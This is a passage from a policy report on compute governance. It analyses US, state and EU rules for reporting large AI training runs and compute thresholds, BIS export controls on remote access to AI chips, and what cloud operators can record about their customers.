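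The duty fell on whoever acquired or developed the machines, so a cloud operator that trained no models would have had to report its clusters. But the proposal did not settle how many chips make a cluster of this size. It specified speed "without sparsity", which rules out the doubled figures on datasheets, but it did not specify the length of the numbers. Since an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, the threshold is either

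10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits

or

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,000 H100s at 8 bits.

A company with 70,000 H100s could not have told from the text whether it had to report. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the faster 8-bit figure, but "for AI training" might support using the slower one if the company trains its models in 16-bit numbers. Newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which widens the gap.

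A rule can avoid this by naming the precision or by using TPP, the measure in the export rules, which is the same for an H100 at either bit length. If the threshold is read as counting 16-bit operations, it would be an aggregate TPP of 1.6 billion.

The two American thresholds also did not match, because a cluster far below 10^20 operations per second could still carry out a reportable run. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 8,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in a year, and 20,000 would do so in 146 days. BIS therefore needed the separate notice from developers, since a list of clusters above the threshold would have left out many that could do such a run. The greenhouse gas rule's tests match more closely, because a site whose boilers fall below the size test can hardly emit enough to reach the reporting threshold.

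### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as one of the 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House (2025) confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March that the January 20 order had revoked it. Some accounts credit *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which was signed three days later. The opening of that order mentions revoking AI policies, but its operative part refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

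The later order required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions under the Biden order that conflicted with the new policy. There was little to rescind in the BIS proposal, because BIS never finalised it and a proposed rule is not binding. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as not finalised in November 2024. The January 2024 survey remains the only round of reports that the government required under the Biden order.

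The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the same power to ask for the same information, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the Biden order, but describes its oversight of "covered frontier models" as voluntary, with no licences or advance clearance. Developers may share such models with the government up to 30 days before release. A draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but the president withdrew it in May over concerns about competition with Chinese models. Examining a model a month before release may show officials more about what it can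 do than any compute figure would, but they may not learn of the model until its training has ended.

### What the state laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to a company once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

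A developer can therefore become subject to the California law on the day it starts a training run and finish the run months later without telling the state about it. The summaries on internal use might reveal that a new model exists, but they do not have to include the amount of compute used to train it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must also register with the state. The state can learn from registration which companies work at this scale, but not what they are training at any given moment.

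Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier AI. Whether any such law requires a training run to be reported depends on which event triggers the duty to report. If that event is a release or an accident, the state learns about a model only once it is in use or has gone wrong.

The federal government wants to replace these state laws with a national approach. A December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the duties stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

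### The European notice

The EU AI Act requires developers to report large training runs, although it is mainly concerned with what the resulting model can do. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, the act presumes a model is this capable once the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission.

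The developer has two weeks to report, counted from when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer knows that it will, whichever comes first. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before they begin pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. It expects this because companies reserve chips long before a large run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notice is due within two weeks, even if the run has not started. If it is below, the developer has to keep track of the model's compute for its whole life, including after release.

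The notice is brief. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and for an explanation of how the developer estimated it. It does not specifically ask where the chips are or who owns them. BIS would have asked about security and test results straight away. In the EU, a developer above the threshold has separate duties to evaluate its model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

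A developer can argue in its notice that its model is not among the most advanced. It bears the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission does not accept the argument that safety measures have made a capable model harmless. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. Because the standard for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might obtain an exemption in a year when the leading models use a hundred times as much. Its developer would still have to notify the Commission, because the notification threshold is fixed, but exemptions reduce the problem of this threshold becoming outdated.

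The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it considers the model's abilities or impact equivalent. If a developer fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate its model and fine the company.

The act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they are placed on the market. A developer that trains a model purely for its own research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, therefore appears to have no duty to give notice. The American proposal did not depend on a model being placed on the market and would have covered models that were never released.

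Developers that were already training or planning a model for the EU market when the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines explain how it interprets the act but do not bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle disagreements about what the act means.

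The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model trained with more compute than this as general-purpose if it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The developer must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, but does not have to notify anyone. A weather model or chess program trained with ten times as much compute is not covered by these rules, because it can do only one kind of task.

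### Two ways to count the operations

The Commission allows developers to estimate compute from the design of the model or from the hardware. For many language models the first method comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text,

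6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

By the hardware method, a cluster of 20,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs

20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second,

and reaches 3.6 × 10^25 after about 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days. It passes the EU line on the fifteenth day. Its developer would have had to notify the Commission well before then, because it could have worked out the total from its plans.

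Under the American proposal, the developer would not have had to report the same run. The run used little more than a third of the 10^26 operations that would require a report, and the cluster had about a fifth of the capacity set by the cluster threshold, if that threshold refers to 16-bit operations. The developer would have to train this model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

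The design formula is convenient before a run because a developer knows how large a model it wants and how much text it has. Model size alone is a poor guide to compute, since compute also depends on the amount of text. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In another, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second model is six times larger but used little more than half the compute.

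The formula only suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through a small part of the network. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the run would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU threshold. A developer who used the full parameter count would overstate the run's compute tenfold.

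Very long inputs cause an error in the other direction, because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes work that the formula leaves out. The Commission's footnote treats this work as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of practically any language model. The paper it cites for the formula, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), instead compares that twelfth with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A large model's width is in the thousands or tens of thousands, so an input of a million tokens can easily exceed the limit. The footnote appears to be a mistake, but the effect on the total is probably small because developers usually train on such long inputs only briefly.

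Unlike TPP, the Commission's method counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run would still take 3.6 × 10^25 operations but would finish in about 26 days. The developer would then have to enter the 8-bit peak speed in the hardware formula, because using the 16-bit figure would mean reporting half the true number of operations.

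The Commission asks for an estimate that the developer honestly believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 10.4 × 10^24, slightly above the 10^25 threshold. This affects few developers as long as most models are well above or well below the threshold.

### What belongs in the count

Even when both methods are exact, they can give different totals because people disagree about which work counts as training. The act's preamble mentions pre-training, generating synthetic data (material a model writes for itself or another model to learn from) and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour). The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

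| Work | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
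| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |

Leaving out the parent model's training compute is probably the most consequential exception. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one, known as distillation, passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the developer in the example has its 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of private text and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 8 × 10^24 operations. Training the small model takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, because it excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the parent.

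The duty to notify can then depend on how synthetic data is treated. If the parent model had generated 11 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded the worst trillion, the total would be 10.6 × 10^24 and the small model would need a notice. The Commission counts discarded tokens because the developer could not have picked out the good samples without producing the bad ones. It exempts public synthetic data, so on a literal reading of the exemption, the total would fall to 1.8 × 10^24 if the developer had put the 10 trillion tokens online for anyone to use. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that a developer who collects text from the internet often cannot tell which of it is machine-generated, but this does not apply to a developer who generated the data itself.

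Trial runs and failed runs are harder to judge. A laboratory may try out many designs before the final run, and those trials make the final run more efficient. Counting them would measure the laboratory's effort more accurately, but the lessons help every later model it builds, and there is no obvious way to divide the trials' compute among those models. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through the lessons people learn. On this reading, if a developer abandons a large run halfway and starts again from scratch, the abandoned part does not count toward the new model's total. The Commission may still know about the abandoned run, because the developer had to notify it as soon as they expected that run to cross the threshold.

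Training after the main run has become a larger part of the work, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The EU and California both add the computation used in this later training to that of the original run. The BIS proposal applied to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, and its definition covered fine-tuning but left unclear whether successive stages should be added together. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Under the BIS proposal, its developer could have argued that these were two separate runs, neither of them reportable.

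### When another company changes the model

Many companies train finished models further for their own purposes. If each had to report the model's full history, thousands of small firms would have to file notices about compute they never used. In the EU, a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines generally presume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but each case is still assessed individually.

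For the model in the example, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 18 days on all 20,000 H100s. Hardly any company that adapts a model for its own customers would come close, but one that reached it would have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk. Often the modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used. The threshold is then a third of the general one, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A modifier who cannot find out the figure for this model would therefore face a threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the one that applies if it knows.

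The original developer has no such allowance. The Commission treats all of that developer's later training as part of the same model, so even a small addition counts towards the total. Companies that modify a model one after another can together add a great deal of compute without any of them reaching the presumption. If three companies in turn each added 10^25 FLOP to the example model, the result would contain 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but each company would have used less than a third of the compute that went into the version it received. Unless the Commission found a significant change on other grounds, it would have only the first developer's figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

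## What must sellers of AI chips report or find out?

A company that ships advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre must find out whom the data centre serves and report some shipments every month, though no US rule requires a chip company to report everything it sells. Both duties come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds firms at once while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

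Before the rule, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared free to rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in nearby countries where firms built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The new rule is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

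### When a shipment needs a licence

A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing to companies from certain countries. These are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. BIS decides applications case by case.

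Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence.

The threshold applies to the computing power that the listed companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold, while an operator with 1,000 H100s that rents 800 to such a company provides 12.7 million and exceeds it.

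BIS is less clear about whether to add up the access of several customers. Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, giving each access to 7.9 million TPP and the two together 15.8 million. The rule's preamble refers to access for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. WilmerHale describes the count as covering access by companies within the rule's scope, which suggests adding the two figures, and a cautious seller would do so.

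A customer that isn't Chinese can also bring a data centre within the rule, because the rule covers access provided "to or for" a listed company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes renting to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a listed company or provides models to one. If a Japanese start-up rents 1,000 H100s and supplies its model to a Chinese retailer, whoever sells chips to the data centre it rents from might therefore need a licence.

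The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there are not exported. National Law Review concludes that it does not cover computing rented from an American site. A Chinese company could rent the same 800 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule. Data centres that American companies run abroad have no such exemption.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

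BIS did not translate the threshold into numbers of chips. National Law Review made the conversion from the manufacturers' performance figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

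The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers of the usual eight-chip kind. If they trained a model for a whole year with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.46 × 10^24 operations,

just under the 10^25 at which a developer has to notify the European Commission. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the Californian and New York laws. The two thresholds roughly agree only for 16-bit training. With 8-bit numbers the same chips would pass the EU threshold after a little over six months.

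BIS set this threshold far lower than the one it proposed for reports in 2024. If the 2024 threshold referred to 16-bit operations, a cluster would have been reportable at about 101,000 H100s, 133 times as many as under the new rule. The thresholds differ in large part because the 2024 proposal was meant to locate the largest American-held clusters, while the new rule restricts what particular foreign companies can use.

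Because TPP measures capacity, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, although at 40 per cent utilisation it can perform only 2.7 × 10^22 operations. A company that rents 700 of them for five years stays below it, but at the same utilisation can perform 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 1,600 times as many.

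### Linked data centres and later changes of use

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among its own connected sites. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one. The link can be digital and does not require a dedicated cable. If an operator rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, each site provides 4.7 million TPP but the total is 14.2 million.

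Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them as one, and to consider keeping the chips that serve listed companies separate from the rest. The firm also suggests that industry comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. Almost every modern cloud company connects its data centres, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how much sharing makes sites count as linked.

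The licence requirement can also arise after the sale. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but the operator now needs a licence, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country. The requirement applies to whoever possesses or is responsible for the chips, even if they had no part in importing them.

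Data centres that were already serving listed companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions.

A seller must tell the buyer that such a change needs BIS's permission and that the buyer must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) suggests that suppliers also consider whether they could detect a change of use after delivery. Detecting one would be hard for a designer whose chips reached the data centre through a server maker.

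### What a seller has to find out

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS included ownership because a company might otherwise avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

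If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before it ships anything, perhaps with other evidence about the data centre's customers, or get a licence. Before this rule, a seller that asked and got no answer might have argued that it knew nothing. Now the missing answer counts against the seller, so data centres that want chips have a strong reason to cooperate.

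A fuel supplier can work from its own sales records, but a chip seller has to ask data centres about their customers, and in some cases about the companies those customers serve. Data centre operators may be reluctant to share their customer lists with a supplier, particularly one that also does business with their competitors.

The duty also depends on the honesty of the data centre, which may misdescribe its customers to get the chips. BIS can ask a seller for the information later, but the seller does not have to report it routinely. If a seller learns that a data centre rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, it can keep the answer on file and ship the goods without telling BIS.

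### The exemption for recommender systems

The seller must file a report with BIS if it relies on the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. A large video app may need thousands of chips to choose what each viewer sees next. BIS exempts these systems because it does not think running them poses the same threat to national security as training an advanced model.

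The exemption applies only if a listed company uses the computing exclusively for such a system. The definition excludes any tool designed or used to generate new content. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent 2,000 H100s to rank its products, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to train a chatbot. Holland & Knight notes that the seller files the report online and that the rule specifies what it must contain.

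These reports should show BIS where large recommender systems run on exported chips. They cannot show whether the customer later uses the hardware for something else. A seller would also have trouble noticing such a change, because the exemption depends on the software and the seller knows mainly about the hardware.

### Monthly reports for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to other users higher than normal in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Shipments to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they are reported each month.

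Law firms differ on who must file the reports. WilmerHale names the "supplier". The first National Law Review article mentions monthly reports "for U.S.-headquartered recipients", which readers could take to mean that the recipients file them. Morrison Foerster names the exporter, reexporter or transferor. A reexporter ships goods under U.S. export controls from one foreign country to another, and a transferor passes them on or changes their use within a country.

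BIS's summary makes the exemption conditional on "certain reporting requirements" without naming who must file the reports, but the structure of the rule supports Morrison Foerster's reading. The licence requirement applies to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. The reports replace the licence, so the same party should have to file them.

This reading also explains most of the disagreement. If a Taiwanese server maker ships machines to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, the server maker is the reexporter and files the report. If the cloud company buys the machines in the United States and sends them to Malaysia, it is both exporter and recipient, and it files. A company that designs chips for its own use would also have to report if it sent them to its own data centre in one of the five countries, even without a sale, as long as the chips were powerful enough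 to fall under the rule.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month. For shipments in December 2026, that is 4 January 2027. National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's export classification, name and stock number
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

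BIS can multiply the quantity by the TPP to work out how much capacity each shipment adds. A shipment of 20,000 B200s to a site in Malaysia would add 720 million TPP, about the same as 45,000 H100s. The duty appears to have no minimum, so a company would have to report even a single server.

Some older export rules require less reporting. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, exporters of certain goods on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list report only twice a year, giving the class of item and the number of units. (The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 countries to coordinate their export controls.) Exporters do not have to report reexports under Part 743, so these reports would not cover the Taiwanese server maker in the example.

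BIS should therefore learn of nearly every lawful shipment of advanced AI chips in the five countries, through either a licence application or a monthly report. A few licence exceptions remain, including one for chips that a company needs for manufacturing. The reports don't describe what the American recipient does with the chips.

### Foundries and packagers

The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packagers to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip. BIS has removed two ways of doing so when the chip's designer is from certain countries, including China and the five countries above. The foundry or packager can then generally overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised" under the regulations.

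Suppose a Malaysian company designs a small chip for network equipment. Under the earlier rule, its foundry could have relied on an attestation that the package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. A low transistor count is generally no longer enough. The foundry has to check where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, since either location can make the rule apply.

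A foundry or packager also needs a licence to ship certain advanced data-centre chips anywhere in the world if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only designers from Taiwan and two groups of countries favoured under US export rules can qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israel. If an Israeli start-up has its data-centre chip made in Taiwan without BIS's approval, the foundry now needs a licence even to send the finished chips to a customer in Germany.

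Foundries also have a reporting duty, under an earlier rule. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to make foundries vet their newer customers more closely and report on transactions with them. These reports have a separate section in the export regulations, § 743.9, listed in the contents of Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 743*. They can alert BIS to an unfamiliar designer that orders large numbers of advanced chips, well before any reach a data centre.

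### Does export law reach computing services?

The rule's critics argue that renting out a computer is not an export, because a customer in Beijing who uses a chip in Malaysia receives the results of the chip's calculations but never the chip. BIS once took this view of cloud services. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, it said that the export regulations do not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

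BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it control remote access to chips through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of the agency's powers but has not passed it. BIS's support for the bill is some evidence that it didn't already have this power, but agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they have, to avoid a lawsuit.

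BIS answers that it is still regulating chips. The licence requirement applies when someone ships a chip knowing that the buyer will put it to a prohibited use, and export law has long restricted goods according to their end use. This is a good argument when the shipment is new. A seller that ships 1,000 H100s to a foreign data centre is plainly exporting goods, and BIS can consider the data centre's plans when it decides whether the export needs a licence.

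The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. BIS relies on its definition of a transfer within a foreign country, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user. On this view, the Japanese operator transfers its chips when it rents them to a Chinese company, even if the chips do not move. The definition supports BIS, but the only new event is the sale of a service, which the earlier guidance placed outside the regulations. WilmerHale add that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre's 90-day licence would lift.

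BIS has also reinterpreted a 2023 control that requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in a listed country. According to the preamble, the control has always covered chips that such a company bought indirectly or that were in a data centre where it was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. BIS tells firms that have broken the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and firms that relied on the earlier guidance have good reason to object.

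The older control has no minimum size, so it can apply where the new threshold does not. If a data centre with 600 H100s rents 350 of them to a Chinese company, those chips total only 5.5 million TPP, less than half the new threshold. But the company uses 58 per cent of the site, so on BIS's reading whoever exported the chips for this purpose needed a licence. Conversely, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s at a site with 10,000 exceeds the new threshold but uses only 8 per cent of the computing, so the older control does not apply.

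If a court sided with the critics, most of the reporting duties in this rule would probably survive. The monthly reports and the duties on foundries concern physical shipments, which export law covers under any interpretation. The licences for existing data centres and for later changes of use would be the most vulnerable. Without them, BIS would have to rely on what a seller could find out before delivery.

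### Sales that nobody reports

Export rules do not cover most of the chip market. How they treat advanced AI chips depends mainly on where the chips are going.

| Destination | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| United States | No report of the sale |
| Most close allies, such as Germany or Japan | A licence application only if the shipment involves a listed company, as buyer or as a large enough user of the data centre |
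| The five countries, American recipient | A monthly report |
| The five countries, other recipients | Usually a licence application |
| China | A licence application |

Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only entities BIS has already approved.

The United States therefore collects more detail about an American company's new servers in Malaysia than about its servers in Texas. No federal rule in force appears to require Nvidia to tell an authority which American companies bought its chips, or how many each received. Analysts can only estimate the number of chips from the revenue in Nvidia's financial reports. In 2024, BIS proposed cluster notices that would have collected some of this information from buyers, but they never became binding.

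In one case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may learn a company's total US sales of a chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China, limits a company's shipments of a product to China to half of its US sales of that product. An applicant would struggle to show that it meets this condition without giving BIS its US sales figure. But it would have to do so only for products it wants to sell in China, and it would not have to break the figure down by buyer.

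The American rules also do not require a seller to report what happens to a chip later. A data centre in Texas that sells 1,000 used H100s to another in Ohio does not need to tell anyone. The buyer may need a licence to export them, but BIS would have no record of who owned them before.

### Proposals for wider reporting

The widest American attempt to control chip sales so far was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for close allies and for small orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the small-order exemption would have let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000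 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year. Cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation for data centres abroad if they accepted limits on where they put their chips and reported to BIS.

After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. A March 2026 draft would have brought back worldwide licensing, but BIS settled on the narrower November rule. BIS would have learned much more about exports under either global scheme, but neither would have covered sales within the United States.

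An authority could fill that gap by extending the monthly reports to all large sales. Nvidia and the server makers already record nearly everything in those reports for their own invoices. The rule could apply only above a minimum size, such as 12 million TPP per buyer per year. A university that bought 20 eight-chip H100 servers, which total 2.5 million TPP, would stay far below that threshold.

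A sales report shows where a chip went first. An authority would need a registry to know who owns it now. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes one for the most advanced AI chips, similar to the registries governments keep for cars. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and every chip would have a unique identifier so that the authority could trace it from one owner to the next. The registry would record who owns a chip, but the authority would need other means to establish where it is.

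Governments outside the United States may first require reports from the buyers of chips. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an article on the small news site The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared its figures with BIS, the two governments could compare them with the monthly reports for American companies.

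Chip companies accept some controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip firms, opened its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule by calling export controls an important tool for national security. But wider reporting would affect chip companies in several ways, most seriously by putting confidential information at risk. A list of Nvidia's customers and their orders would reveal which AI company was about to expand and by how much, so a leaked list would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Publishing only an industry total would not help much, since Nvidia accounts for most of it.

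Sellers could also argue that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers in other countries if the American government records every purchase. This concern is weaker for domestic sales, because an American data centre would gain little by switching suppliers if the duty applied to everyone who sells AI chips in the United States.

The amount of work would depend on the design. A monthly list of large sales adds little for a firm that already keeps the records, whereas a registry would also have to include second-hand dealers and companies that replace failed chips or scrap old ones. Each change an owner forgot to report would leave an error in the registry, and these errors would build up as the chips aged.

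A requirement to report domestic sales would also need a legal basis other than export law, which does not apply to a sale from California to Texas. The Defense Production Act is the obvious candidate. Questions about how many chips a company made and who bought them fit the act better than the questions about model testing that BIS planned to ask in 2024. A president could therefore probably require such reports without a new law, though a successor could end them just as easily.

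## What can cloud and data centre operators report about their customers?

The seller of a chip usually loses track of it after delivery. The data centre operator can see who is paying for the chip, how long they have had it and how heavily they use it, without reading the customer's data. The operator cannot reliably tell whether a customer is training a model, or which model it is. In January 2024 the US government proposed that cloud companies report what they know about large training runs by foreign customers. Some governments also collect figures from data centres because of their electricity use.

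### Chips, floor space and finished models

Most proposals for reporting by operators concern cloud companies that rent out chips. These companies own the machines and meter their use to bill customers, who install their own software and can train any model they like.

A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. It knows how much electricity each customer uses, but it usually has no access to the servers and may not know which chips they contain. If a customer trained a model on 10,000 H100s in a rented hall, the colocation company's records would show little more than high electricity use. The customer might also rent those chips to others, and the colocation company would then have no direct dealings with the user.

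Other companies sell access to a finished model and charge for the text it processes and generates. They run the model themselves, so they know which one is in use. Their customers cannot train models, apart from any fine-tuning the company offers, so reports on those customers would reveal little about training. Heim and colleagues leave these services out of their scheme. The January 2024 proposal appears to have left them out too, since it covered services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

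### What an operator records

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators and read operators' privacy policies to find out what they collect from customers who rent chips.

| Record | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who is paying | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly ever |
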